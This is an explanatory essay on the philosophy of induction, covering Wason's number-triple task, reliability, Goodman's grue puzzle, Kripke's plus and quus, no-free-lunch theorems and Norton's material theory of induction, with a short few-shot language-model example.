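# Whether general principles can be reliably induced from a few worked examples

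## What is it to draw a principle from a few examples?

Drawing a principle from examples means reasoning from particular cases with known results to a general statement that also covers new cases. Philosophers call this induction. A child does it when working out from a handful of words how a language forms plurals, and a lawyer does it when inferring a rule from an old judgment. But many general statements usually fit a small set of cases, and they give different results for new ones.

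Someone writes down 2, 4, 6, explains that the triple conforms to a rule, and asks what the rule is. The rule could be "even numbers rising by two", "any rising numbers" or "any three positive numbers". Because 2, 4, 6 fits all three, it can't distinguish between them, but other triples can. The triple 1, 2, 3 fits only the second and third rules, and 6, 4, 2 fits only the third.

| Rule | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 4, 2 |
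|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers rising by two | fits | does not fit | does not fit |
| Any rising numbers | fits | fits | does not fit |
| Any three positive numbers | fits | fits | fits |

The psychologist Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, built an experiment on this triple, and his rule was any rising numbers. Learning that 1, 2, 3 conforms and that 6, 4, 2 does not rules out two of the candidates in the table. But it doesn't establish that the rule is "any rising numbers", because "rising numbers below a thousand" also fits, as do an unlimited number of other rules.

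### The terms

An example is any case a learner sees, such as the triple 2, 4, 6 on its own. It becomes a worked example when someone attaches the correct result ("conforms"), and often the reasoning ("because each number is larger than the one before"). The reasoning can reveal far more than the result. Here the result alone is consistent with every rule in the table, but the reasoning nearly states the rule "any rising numbers". A worked example can also carry a negative result, as when the learner hears that 6, 4, 2 does not conform.

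A rule is a statement that determines the result for every case of some kind, seen or unseen. "Any rising numbers" determines whether 1, 17, 23 fits, and does the same for every other triple. "Most of the triples so far went up" doesn't determine whether the next one fits, so it is a report rather than a rule. "Each number exceeds the one before it" and "the numbers stand in order of size, smallest first, with no repeats" are the same rule despite their different wording, because any triple that fits one also fits the other.

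A principle is a rule of wide scope, usually offered with a reason that supports it. The difference between a rule and a principle is one of degree. A number puzzle is a poor place to look for a principle, since the setter can pick a rule for no reason. The nearest thing would be "only the order of the numbers matters, not the distance between them", which explains why 1, 2, 3 and 1, 50, 99 should get the same answer. Critics can test a bare rule only against cases, but when a reason comes with it, they can also ask whether the reason is good.

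Rival rules agree on every example seen so far but disagree on at least one unseen case. Which rules are rivals therefore depends on what the learner has seen. All the rules in the table are rivals for a learner who has seen only 2, 4, 6. Once the learner finds out that 1, 2, 3 also conforms, "even numbers rising by two" is wrong and no longer a rival. Indeterminacy means that rivals remain.

Inductive bias is a neutral term for whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another before the examples decide between them. Gordon and desJardins, in a survey of how machine-learning systems choose their biases, quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances". Given 2, 4, 6, a learner who always takes the narrowest available rule will answer "even numbers rising by two", while one who takes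 the widest will answer "any three positive numbers". Bias can also come from the person who sets the problem. Wason told his subjects that the rule concerned a relation between the numbers, not their absolute size, which ruled out "any three positive numbers" before they had tried any triples. Gordon and desJardins later widen the term to include consistency with the examples. Mitchell's narrower sense is more useful here because it separates what the examples contribute from what the learner brings to them.

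### Getting the next case right, stating the rule, knowing that it is right

The intended rule is the one that the person who chose the examples had in mind. Suppose it is "any rising numbers", but a learner has settled on "even numbers rising by two". The learner will correctly say that 8, 10, 12 fits the rule and that 9, 5, 1 does not. The learner can keep answering correctly with the wrong rule, and the mistake will show only when a triple like 1, 2, 3 comes up, which fits the intended rule but not the learner's.

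Getting the next case right is therefore different from stating the intended rule. Wason told subjects that their aim was "not simply to find numbers which conform to the rule", but to discover the rule itself. He also cites work by Hull (1920) and Smoke (1932) in which people could use a concept accurately before they could put it correctly into words. In Wason's task, such a person would sort every triple correctly but state the wrong rule or be unable to state one.

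Computer scientists draw a similar distinction more precisely. In a model that goes back to E. Mark Gold, an opponent reveals the strings of a hidden language one at a time, and after each string an algorithm must guess which language on a list is the hidden one. The algorithm has identified the language "in the limit" if its guess is always correct from some finite step onwards. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) contrasts this task with another, in which the algorithm only has to produce new strings that belong to the language. The equivalent in the number puzzle is correctly writing down 3, 8, 40 without explaining why they fit.

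Knowing that the rule is right is harder still. A learner who answers "any rising numbers" may be correct but unable to tell. Wason asked his subjects to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident, but a learner can feel as confident of a false rule as of a true one. To know, the learner needs a reason to exclude rival rules, and fitting the examples is not enough because the rivals fit them too.

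The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example of an ornithologist who sees one black raven, concludes that all ravens are black, and keeps to that unless a raven of another colour appears. If all ravens are in fact black, the ornithologist has been right since the first bird. Yet no observation ever proves it, because the next raven could always be white. The entry describes this with William James's phrase "no bell tolls". In a classroom, the pupil's correct answer, the pupil's correct statement of the rule and the teacher's nod tend to come within a minute of each other, which may be why people so easily take the correct answer as evidence of the other two.

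### Reliability

Reliability is a property of the method a learner uses to guess about 2, 4, 6, rather than of the single guess. In *How to Think about Reliability*, the philosopher Alston (1995) makes this point about generalising from instances. Each act of generalising happens once and its product is either true or false, so only a repeatable type of inference can have a success rate.

Reliability here means how often a method's rules give the right result on new cases, for a stated number of examples n and the mix of problems D that the method actually meets. Each trial draws a problem from D, gives the method M a set of n worked examples, and tests the rule M returns on a new case from the same problem. The reliability R(M, n, D) is the long-run share of trials in which the rule gives the right result. In *Reliable Reasoning*, Harman and Kulkarni use essentially the same measure but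 state it as the expected percentage of errors.

A rule's score can depend heavily on D, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the intended rule is "any rising numbers" and the new cases are triples drawn at random from the whole numbers 1 to 10, repeats allowed. Of the 1,000 possible triples, 120 rise, and just three of those (2, 4, 6 and 4, 6, 8 and 6, 8, 10) are even numbers rising by two. A learner who holds "even numbers rising by two" is wrong only on the other 117 rising triples, and so scores 88.3 per cent. A learner who holds "any three positive numbers" accepts everything and scores 12 per cent. If the new cases are rising triples only, the first learner's score drops to 2.5 per cent and the second's rises to 100 per cent, though neither has changed their rule. These are scores for single rules on a single problem. A method's reliability is the average of such scores over many problems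 and many draws of examples, but that average is sensitive to D in the same way.

Alston would instead ask what proportion of the generalisations themselves are true, and both learners would score zero. Counting results on new cases is more forgiving, and it suits fields in which people mainly want the next decision to be right. But a high figure is then no evidence that anyone has found the intended rule.

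The figure also depends on how one describes the method. Alston discusses Richard Feldman's problem of generality, which is that any single act of belief-forming belongs to indefinitely many types, including "processes that occur on Wednesday", and these types differ in reliability. Someone who guesses a rule from 2, 4, 6 is generalising from one example, but also from an example that a puzzle-setter picked, and is perhaps also taking the narrowest rule that fits. Alston thinks that psychological facts can single out the type that counts. Whether or not he is right, a claim that induction from a few examples is reliable or unreliable is incomplete until someone specifies the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) lists hasty generalisation among the processes that frequently lead to false beliefs. That is surely correct, but calling a generalisation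 "hasty" already judges it to be a bad one, and it remains an open question which generalisations from few cases are hasty.

Alston treats reliability as a disposition, like the elasticity of a rubber band that nobody stretches, so an atlas no one has opened can still be reliable. Estimating that disposition takes enough trial cases, and enough variety among them. Almost any method of generalising will fail somewhere if one is free to imagine strange enough circumstances, so the natural limit on the range of trials is the cases in which people will use the method. Those cases can change, and an estimate of reliability made for the old ones then no longer holds. In Abstracta's *Special Issue III* (2009), a symposium on the book by Harman and Kulkarni, Glenn Shafer objects to their theory's assumption that new cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. He recalls that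 when Jacob Bernoulli proposed to learn from past deaths how probable it is that a young person will outlive an old one, Leibniz answered, in their exchange of 1703, that new diseases attack mankind, so no number of past deaths sets limits on future ones.

The definition assumes that the worked examples are correct. Alston, following Alvin Goldman, calls an inference conditionally reliable if it mostly yields truths when its inputs are true, so a method that goes wrong because someone mislabelled an example has not failed in that sense. In formal learning theory, a method instead counts as reliable if it eventually settles on the right answer whatever the observations turn out to be. The ornithologist's method passes that test even if the first white raven is the millionth bird, but a guarantee about the eventual outcome is of little help when there are only three examples.

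### What counts as right

A judge with a single precedent may find that it fits more than one rule. Suppose an earlier court held a hotel liable for a coat stolen from its cloakroom, and a restaurant's customer now sues over a stolen umbrella. The old decision fits a rule about hotels, but also a rule about any business that takes charge of its customers' things. A moral philosopher may start from the verdicts that it is permissible to steer a runaway tram away from five people and towards one person, but not to push a man into its path to save the five. Both verdicts fit a ban on using a person as a means as well as a ban on killing with one's own hands. A language model, a program trained to continue text, may have three examples in its prompt, such as film reviews labelled "good", "good" and "bad". If the good reviews are also the long ones, the labels fit a rule about length as well as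 a rule about praise.

The indeterminacy is the same in all three cases, but what counts as a right answer differs. Whoever wrote the demonstrations for the language model normally has a stock of other labeled reviews, against which anyone can count the model's errors. In court, the right answer is an authoritative decision. The judge's own ruling on the umbrella helps make its outcome the right one, at least until a higher court reverses it. There may never have been one intended rule behind the precedent if the earlier judges agreed on the result for different reasons. The philosopher has neither labels nor a higher court, so the most anyone can ask for is a judgment that stands up to argument, and a competent opponent may still defend the opposite.

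Alston observes that what counts as a favourable case depends on what is being assessed. For a clock it is showing the correct time, and for a medicine it is some improvement in the patient. The same is true of methods for drawing principles. A language model that scores ninety per cent agrees with a set of labels ninety per cent of the time. For a judge, the nearest equivalent would be agreement with what later courts decide. For a philosopher, it would be agreement with the considered judgments of other people, who could all be mistaken.

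## Why do a few examples fit many different principles?

Whether the standard is a stock of labels, a later court or other people's considered judgment, the learner has to reason from seen cases to unseen ones. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that nobody can justify that step without circular reasoning. To infer that bread will nourish people tomorrow because it always has, we must assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. We can't establish that assumption by logic, since bread could stop nourishing people without contradiction. Nor can we establish it from experience, because treating nature's past regularity as evidence about tomorrow already assumes it. Hume didn't expect people to stop generalising, and he thought they did it from habit rather than argument. Bertrand Russell later gave the example of a chicken that expects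 food from the man who has fed it every day, but is eventually killed by him.

Even if someone answered Hume and could guarantee that patterns in past cases will continue, a learner would still need to know which pattern to extend, because any set of past cases contains several patterns that continue differently. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) distinguishes justifying induction from describing what it consists of, and counts Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue" as a problem of description.

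### Green and grue

Goodman, an American philosopher, published the puzzle in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). It uses a future date t, such as the first day of 2100. A thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. An emerald dug up and examined in 2090 is grue if it is green, and one that stays buried until 2110 is grue if it is blue, so neither has to change colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) uses a variant in which a grue thing is green before t and blue afterwards. Things must change colour to be grue in this version, but the puzzle is the same.

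An object is "grue" if it is examined before 2100 and is green, or if it is not examined before 2100 and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If these emeralds support "all emeralds are green", they also support "all emeralds are grue". But an emerald that nobody examines until 2100 should be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

Probability theory gives the same result. Let G be "all emeralds are green", R be "all emeralds are grue", and E be the observation that the emeralds examined so far were green. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

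P(G | E) / P(R | E) = [P(E | G) / P(E | R)] × [P(G) / P(R)]

Both hypotheses imply E, so P(E | G) and P(E | R) are both 1, and the first ratio on the right is also 1. The odds between green and grue are therefore the same after a million emeralds as they were before the first. Someone who began by thinking G vastly more likely may still think so, but the emeralds give no support to that preference. Waiting until 2100 doesn't help much, because a green emerald found that year refutes this version of R but not the version in which t is 2200.

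### Simplicity and the language of rules

Goodman argued that whether a word needs a date in its definition depends on which words the speaker starts with. He was answering the objection that "grue" is a contrived word with a date in its definition, and that a sensible learner prefers the simpler hypothesis. He introduced a companion word, "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before t and to green things not examined before t. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green" and "blue".

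| Word | For a speaker of "green" and "blue" | For a speaker of "grue" and "bleen" |
|---|---|---|
| Green | a basic word | grue if someone examines it before t, otherwise bleen |
| Grue | green if someone examines it before t, otherwise blue | a basic word |

The terms of each vocabulary can be defined in the other in the same way. "All emeralds are green" is the shorter hypothesis in our vocabulary, but "all emeralds are grue" is shorter in a vocabulary where "grue" is a basic term. A learner who always takes the shortest rule will therefore choose a different rule depending on the vocabulary.

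A decent reply is that a colour sensor can separate green stones from blue ones without a clock, whereas sorting grue from bleen requires knowing the date of examination. This asymmetry is real, and it is probably what people mean when they call grue artificial. But relying on it requires expecting the sensor to respond to the same colours after t as before, which is also a generalisation from past cases.

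The problem also arises with notations in real use. The short rule "a one followed only by zeros" describes 10, 100 and 1,000 in decimal notation, but in binary it describes the numbers we call 2, 4 and 8. A learner who prefers shorter written rules will therefore tend to favour powers of ten in decimal and powers of two in binary.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov, founders of the mathematical theory of description length, showed that there is a limit to this dependence. Write K_A(r) for the length of the shortest description of a rule r in a programming language A. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that

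|K_A(r) − K_B(r)| ≤ c

for every rule r. The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. When a learner has a great deal of data, a fixed c hardly matters. But three yes-or-no results carry at most three bits of information, and a translation program normally runs to far more than that. With so few examples, the choice of language can easily outweigh everything the examples contribute.

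So anyone who appeals to simplicity needs a reason to prefer one language. Goodman based his preference on past usage. He called a word entrenched if people had often projected it, meaning that they had used it to extend past cases to new ones. "Green" is far more entrenched than "grue". When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well and conflict, he preferred the one with the better entrenched words. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) explains why Goodman would be content with an appeal to practice. He thought that we justify even a deduction by showing that it conforms to the accepted rules of deductive inference, and he saw no reason to ask more of induction. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965, published online in 2022) contends that entrenchment doesn't solve the puzzle. Entrenchment explains which guess people will make, but it is much harder to see how it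 bears on whether the guess will come true. A community that had always spoken of grue would have the same record of success up to t, and its entrenched word would be "grue".

In his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", W. V. Quine proposed that only words for natural kinds, groupings that exist in nature and not just in our vocabulary, support generalisation from instances. He added that people are born with a sense of which things are alike, and that natural selection has made this sense roughly match the world, because animals that generalise badly tend to die young. This plausibly explains why humans agree so readily about green, but natural selection could not have favoured green over a version of grue whose date is still in the future. An ancestor who expected plants to be grue would have eaten the same plants, and survived as well, as one who expected them to be green.

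David Lewis argued in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) that some properties are objectively more natural than others, meaning that things that share them really resemble each other. Green is not among the most basic properties in physics, but on this view it is far more natural than grue. If Lewis is right, the mirror symmetry between the two vocabularies is only verbal, and simplicity should be measured in a language whose basic words stand for natural properties. That justifies preferring green if we already know which properties are natural. But scientists learn which properties are natural from observed cases, and those fit green and grue equally well. Norton (2022), in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, gives up the search for a general criterion and holds that particular facts about a subject justify generalisations within it.

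### Plus and quus

The next emerald has a colour, which can help settle which of the rival rules is correct. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein challenged the natural assumption that a teacher's intention does the same when the examples come from a teacher. He imagines a pupil who has learned to write a series by adding two each time. The pupil does well up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, he replies that he is going on in the same way. He has taken "add two" as we would take "add two up to 1,000, four up to 2,000, and so on", and nothing he wrote before 1,000 counts against that reading.

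Saul Kripke developed this into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57, and now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

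Plus and quus both give 22 for 12 and 10, and 110 for 55 and 55. Every sum this person has ever done fits both. Kripke's sceptic agrees that the suggestion that the person meant quus is wild and surely false, but asks which fact about the person makes it false.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses how much the sceptic concedes. The person may have a perfect memory and make no arithmetical mistakes, and they may cite anything about their past behaviour or state of mind. The sceptic doubts whether there is any fact about which function they meant, not just whether we could discover it. That makes quus more disturbing than grue for anyone who learns from worked examples. A puzzled pupil can normally ask the teacher which rule the examples illustrate, but if the sceptic is right, the teacher's own past thoughts fit rival rules too.

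Adding a rule to the examples doesn't settle which principle they express, because the words of the rule can be reinterpreted too. The person may have learned addition as a procedure rather than a list of sums: to add x and y, they count out x marbles in one heap and y in another, push the heaps together, and count the result. But they have counted only finitely many heaps, so the sceptic can suggest that by "count" they meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the usual way, unless it was made by joining two heaps and either held 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. Every count the person has made so far fits both meanings. An instruction explaining "count" would use further words that the person has also applied to finitely many cases, and the sceptic could reinterpret those as well. Anyone who insists that the last rule in the chain has only one reading still has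 to explain what rules out the others, which was the original question.

Kripke rejects around ten facts that might determine what someone meant, including simplicity. In his view, simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about what someone meant, but it doesn't explain what would make either one true.

More philosophers have defended the view that to mean plus is to be disposed to answer with the sum. But a human being's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before dying, and a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers fits every answer the person would ever give. Simon Blackburn replies that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though nobody will ever get it there, so perhaps people also have dispositions that extend to numbers they will never reach. Paul Boghossian answers that a glass on Alpha Centauri would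 still be the same glass, whereas a person who could add those numbers would need a brain the size of the universe. A person with such a brain could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this shows that ordinary people have the potential to be world champion.

People also make systematic mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If their dispositions determine what they mean by "+", 28 is the correct answer to the question as they understand it, and they have made no mistake.

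Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, proposes that we stop looking for a fact that settles what Jones means by "plus". Instead, we may say that Jones means addition when Jones's answers agree with the community's in enough cases, especially simple ones. This practice is useful because it lets a customer who wants five apples tell an ordinary grocer from one with quus-like habits. But the community's past sums are also finite and fit some version of quus, so agreement with the community can't single out plus unless something else does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian and others have also questioned whether the proposal is coherent. Saying that people speak correctly when they follow this test for ascribing meaning assumes that there is such a thing as following a test, which the sceptic denied.

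Wittgenstein's own text points in another direction. Straight after he states the paradox that any course of action can accord with a rule on some interpretation, he calls it a misunderstanding, and says that there is "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". John McDowell and other critics think that Kripke gave this passage too little weight. The regress from "plus" to "count" gets going only if understanding a rule always means putting an interpretation on it. A trained adder doesn't interpret the plus sign. They simply add, and their grasp of the rule consists in what they do and in what they and others treat as a mistake. (Wittgenstein also insists that following a rule differs from thinking that one is following it, so something besides the follower's impression has to count.)

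This is a good diagnosis of how the regress starts, though philosophers dispute whether it also answers the sceptic. Verheggen's *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* introduces a volume on the argument, and Reiland's *Rule-Following II* surveys recent solutions and a newer puzzle from Boghossian and Crispin Wright. Wittgenstein's remark helps explain why teaching by example usually works. Teacher and pupil react alike to the first few terms of a series, and the pupil who writes 1,004 is a rare exception. Their shared reaction is an inductive bias in the sense already defined, and it does not reduce the number of rules that fit 2, 4, 6, 8.

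### Counting what the examples leave open

Both puzzles depend on an invented rule, but counting gives the same result without one. Ten cases, each with the answer yes or no, can be labelled in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Once a learner has seen the answers to three of them, 2⁷ = 128 labellings are still consistent with those answers. For any unseen case, these labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only on that case. The case is therefore labelled yes in exactly 64 of them and no in the other 64.

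Suppose that all three answers so far were yes. One learner predicts yes for the remaining seven cases. A contrarian predicts no for all seven, and a third learner tosses a coin for each and writes down the results. Each of them does equally well across the 128 possibilities:

| Unseen cases right, out of 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labellings | 1 | 7 | 21 | 35 | 35 | 21 | 7 | 1 |

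All three learners average 3.5 right out of seven, and any other method would also average half. Giving more examples doesn't help. Even after nine answers, two labellings remain, one with yes for the tenth case and one with no.

In the 1990s the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions of this result, known as no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert took them to show that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. One of his examples is cross-validation, a standard procedure in which a researcher holds back part of the data, tests several methods on that part and keeps the best. He compared it with anti-cross-validation, which follows the same steps but keeps the worst method. Wolpert argued that the two procedures are equally justified unless one makes assumptions about the problems they will be used on.

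The main objection is that an average counting all 128 labellings equally treats the answer to each unseen case as a coin toss, independent of earlier answers. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Rao and colleagues, who in 1995 called this "the definition of a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". It is unsurprising that all methods do equally badly in such a universe. George Boole made much the same point in 1854. He wrote that if each ball in a bag is independently as likely to be black as white, past draws (with the ball put back each time) have no effect on what to expect of future ones.

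Wolpert was aware of the objection and replied that anyone who weights the possibilities unequally needs a reason for those weights, and that as many weightings favour the contrarian as favour the contrarian's opponent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that equal weights are also an assumption, so Wolpert needs a reason for his, and that counting weightings raises the same question again, since the weightings must themselves be weighted. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of the objective chance of facing one learning problem rather than another. Their reply seems right, because not knowing how the possibilities are weighted is no reason to think they are weighted equally.

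A weaker result holds without averaging. For most standard learning problems, any method that goes from data to conclusions by a fixed procedure, and uses nothing else, does badly in some situation where another method does well. In the ten-case example, if the unseen answers are all no, the learner who extends the three yeses gets every one wrong and the contrarian gets every one right. Every method that uses the data alone is therefore biased towards some situations and against others.

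An assumption about which labellings are possible can greatly reduce the number that fit the examples. Suppose the ten cases are in order, and the learner knows that the answers are no up to some point and yes from there on. Only 11 of the 1,024 labellings have that shape. If the learner sees that case 3 is no and that cases 6 and 9 are yes, the first yes must be case 4, 5 or 6. That leaves three labellings, whereas 128 would fit the same three answers without the assumption. The three labellings agree on five of the seven unseen cases and disagree only on cases 4 and 5.

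Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that many standard methods take both data and an explicit set of candidate rules as input, and that one can justify a method by showing that it does well relative to whatever set the user supplies. This is a real justification, but it leaves the original question to the user, who has to choose the set.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) holds that one can prove inductive learning works if one prefers the simplest theory that fits and assumes a general bias towards structured environments. It defends this assumption on the ground that the alternative, in which general learning is futile, contradicts our experience. The alternative does contradict our experience, but that experience is of past learning, and using it to justify future learning assumes induction, which is the circularity Hume identified.

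### Exotic and ordinary rivals

The sequence 1, 2, 3 fits "any rising numbers" but not "even numbers rising by two", so anyone can use it to test between the two rules now. Green and grue don't differ until 2100, and plus differs from the most careful versions of quus only for numbers too long to add. Whether rival principles can be tested against each other now matters more for the use of examples than anything the rivals have in common.

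An exotic rival gives the same answer as the accepted rule on every case a learner could have seen by now, and differs only beyond some boundary that nobody has a reason to suspect. Grue is the standard example. An ordinary rival is a rule that a sensible person might propose, and it differs from the accepted rule on cases the learner could already encounter. If examples are drawn at random and a rival differs from the true rule on a share d of cases, the probability that it fits all n examples is (1 − d)ⁿ. "Even numbers rising by two" gives the wrong answer on 117 of the 1,000 triples counted earlier, so d is 0.117. It fits three random triples about 69 per cent of the time, and thirty about 2 per cent of the time. For grue, d is zero until t, so it fits every example drawn before then, however many there are.

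Exotic rivals therefore can't explain why small samples are less reliable than large ones, because they are as plentiful after a million examples as after three. If they were the practical problem, a chemist with a million measurements would be no better off than one with three, and the history of chemistry shows otherwise. (This argument relies on past experience, so Hume's objection applies to it, as it does to the rest of science.) People also tend to dismiss the same exotic rivals, so a teacher and a pupil rarely misunderstand each other because of one. Their misunderstandings come from ordinary rivals, when each has settled on a different reasonable rule and the few examples they share haven't yet exposed the difference.

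The boundary between ordinary rivals and ones like grue depends on what one knows. Like grue, the principle "Water contracts as it cools to about 4°C and expands below that" describes a uniform pattern that changes at a certain point. Someone who had never cooled water below 10°C might dismiss it as contrived, but it is true. It counts as an ordinary rival because a thermometer and a cold night are enough to test it. Similarly, a judge who has only the case of the stolen coat can ignore a rule that makes hotels liable until 2100. The rules about hotels and about any business that takes charge of its customers' things could lead the judge to decide the umbrella case wrongly, and a decision or two about restaurants would begin to distinguish between them.

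## When is one example enough?

A chemist can often generalize confidently from a single sample, while a judge who has only the case of the stolen coat can't tell how far its rule extends. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill observed in *A System of Logic* (1843) that when a chemist announces the properties of a new substance, people who trust the chemist's accuracy accept that every other sample will have the same properties. They may want the experiment repeated if they suspect a mistake, but they don't think one properly made experiment is too few. By contrast, Mill thought that all the black crows ever observed would not outweigh the word of one reliable witness who reported catching a grey crow in an unexplored region.

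He asked why a single instance is sometimes enough for a complete induction, when in other cases myriads of instances without a known exception do so little to establish a general claim. Anyone who could answer, he wrote, had "solved the problem of induction". (That phrase did not yet refer specifically to Hume's argument, as Norton notes in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*. Mill meant this unevenness.)

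Mill came close to an answer when he compared a belief about swans with one about men. Europeans saw only white swans for thousands of years and wrongly concluded that all swans are white. They had slightly less complete testimony that no men have heads below their shoulders, because the Roman naturalist Pliny had reported some, yet they were right to disbelieve him. Mill said most people find it easier to believe that birds vary in colour than that men vary in the position of their main organs. He thought nobody could explain why they are right without a fuller theory of induction. But his remark already relies on one fact about plumage and another about anatomy, which explain the difference better than any count of swans or men.

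### Bismuth and wax

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, builds a general theory on facts of this kind. He starts from two inferences:

- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C. Therefore all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C. Therefore all samples of wax melt at 91°C.

When chemistry textbooks give an element's melting point, they generalize from a few measured samples to all samples of that element. The same inference is poor for wax, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Both inferences have the form "some As are B, therefore all As are B", so anyone who judges them only by form must accept both or neither.

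Requiring the As to belong to a uniform class repairs the rule only if the rule specifies how they must be uniform. Two lumps of bismuth can differ in shape and location, as long as they are alike in whatever fixes the melting point. Saying what that is requires facts about bismuth, and the rule is then no longer purely formal. Without such facts, "uniform" just means "such that the inference works". Norton makes the same complaint about Mill's principle that the course of nature is uniform. Mill knew that it isn't uniform in every respect, since nobody expects next year's rain and sunshine to come in the same order as this year's. He wrote that whatever is true in one case is true in all cases of a certain description, and that "the only difficulty is, to find what description".

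Norton concludes that facts about the subject make an induction good, not a universal form of inference. He calls the fact that justifies a particular induction its material postulate. For bismuth, the postulate is that samples of an element generally agree in their physical properties. There is no corresponding fact for wax. Norton's slogan, "All induction is local", means that a fact can justify inductions only in the domain where it holds.

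The word "generally" matters because some elements, such as sulfur, occur in several forms with different melting points. Someone who measures one sample of bismuth therefore takes a small risk that bismuth is like sulfur. Norton thinks identifying the risk this precisely is an advantage of his theory. Nobody can estimate how often "some, therefore all" succeeds across every subject, but chemists can investigate how many elements have several forms. He adds that learning facts makes later inductions stronger. Before Lavoisier and his successors worked out which substances were elements and compounds, chemists could not easily tell which properties would be the same in every sample. Afterwards, the same measurement supported a much wider conclusion.

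In the limiting case, the background facts and the evidence together entail the conclusion. Norton's example is Newton's argument for the inverse-square law of gravity. Suppose that the sun attracts every planet with a force proportional to 1/rⁿ, where r is the distance and n is unknown. Newton showed that for a nearly circular orbit, the angle between one closest approach to the sun and the next depends only on n:

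angle = 360° / √(3 − n)

If a planet always comes closest to the sun at the same point of its orbit, the angle is 360°. The square root must then be 1, so n is 2. (An angle of 363° would have made n about 2.016.) One planet's orbit is therefore enough to pick out the right value of n from infinitely many possibilities. But this works only because Newton had already assumed that the force varies as a power of the distance, and that the power is the same for every planet.

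### Where do the background facts come from?

The fact about elements is itself a generalisation, so it seems to need justification too. Norton replies by citing more science. Samples of an element are alike because they consist of atoms of one type, mostly arranged in the same way, and chemists and physicists established this through investigations that relied on further facts. He admits that this starts a regress but considers it ordinary, since a scientist who keeps answering "why do you believe that?" will go through the same steps. Someone who believes in a universal rule of induction has to justify that rule with a second rule, and the second with a third, which no scientist does.

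Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, asks how, on Norton's theory, anyone could have made the first induction. He takes Norton to hold that to learn a fact by induction, one must already know the fact that licenses it. Just before people had any inductive knowledge, they knew only what they had observed, whatever follows from it deductively, and anything they could know without experience. The licence for the first induction has to be among these things. But all the licensing facts Norton offers go far beyond observation, and people could learn them only with the help of earlier inductions. The first piece of inductive knowledge would therefore require an earlier piece, which is impossible. Worrall (2010), in *For universal rules, against induction*, similarly objects that Norton's local inductions need general principles, and that justifying those principles brings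 back the old problem of induction.

In 2003 Norton suggested that the chain of justifications for an induction might end in brute facts of experience. Kelly replies that the sceptic about induction already grants all our observations, and that the difficulty is how to infer anything beyond them.

Norton has since given several other replies. In *A Material Solution to the Problem of Induction*, Norton (2009) doubts that our ancestors ever had observations but no general knowledge. He argues that even "the ball is red" requires some general understanding of balls and colours. Kelly thinks that sorting red things from others may be only a skill, which is different from knowing that a generalisation is true. Norton's better reply is that Kelly pictures knowledge as a tower, in which each stone rests only on lower ones, whereas science is more like an arch, in which stones support each other.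 Astronomers fit an ellipse to the observed positions of Venus because Newton's law implies that planets move in ellipses, and such ellipses are part of the evidence for the law. Scientists use hypotheses as builders use scaffolding to hold up an unfinished arch. They provisionally assume the fact that licenses an induction and make the induction, but they must later find support for the assumption or give up the conclusion.

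This is an accurate picture of how sciences begin, and it shows that an induction can start before anyone knows the fact that would license it. It is much less clear that it answers Hume, because the later investigations are themselves inductions that rely on other hypotheses, and false propositions can also support each other. Norton accepts that rival systems are possible, and gives the example of a conspiracy theorist who treats the absence of evidence as proof of a cover-up. He expects such systems to fail as they extend to more subjects. They often have, but inferring that they will is another induction from the cases seen so far. Norton's fallback is that if his theory can't stop the regress, it does no worse than any other account of induction.

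Kelly accepts what Norton says about bismuth and wax, and remarks that few people would deny it, so his objection leaves Norton's answer to Mill intact. But he disputes that all induction is local. He cites Marc Lange, who found many examples in the history of astronomy and ecology where scientists with almost no relevant theory justifiably extended a pattern to unexamined cases. Norton himself gives similar examples in *A Survey of Inductive Generalization* (2002). People knew, for instance, that salting preserves food long before they knew about the micro-organisms that salt destroys.

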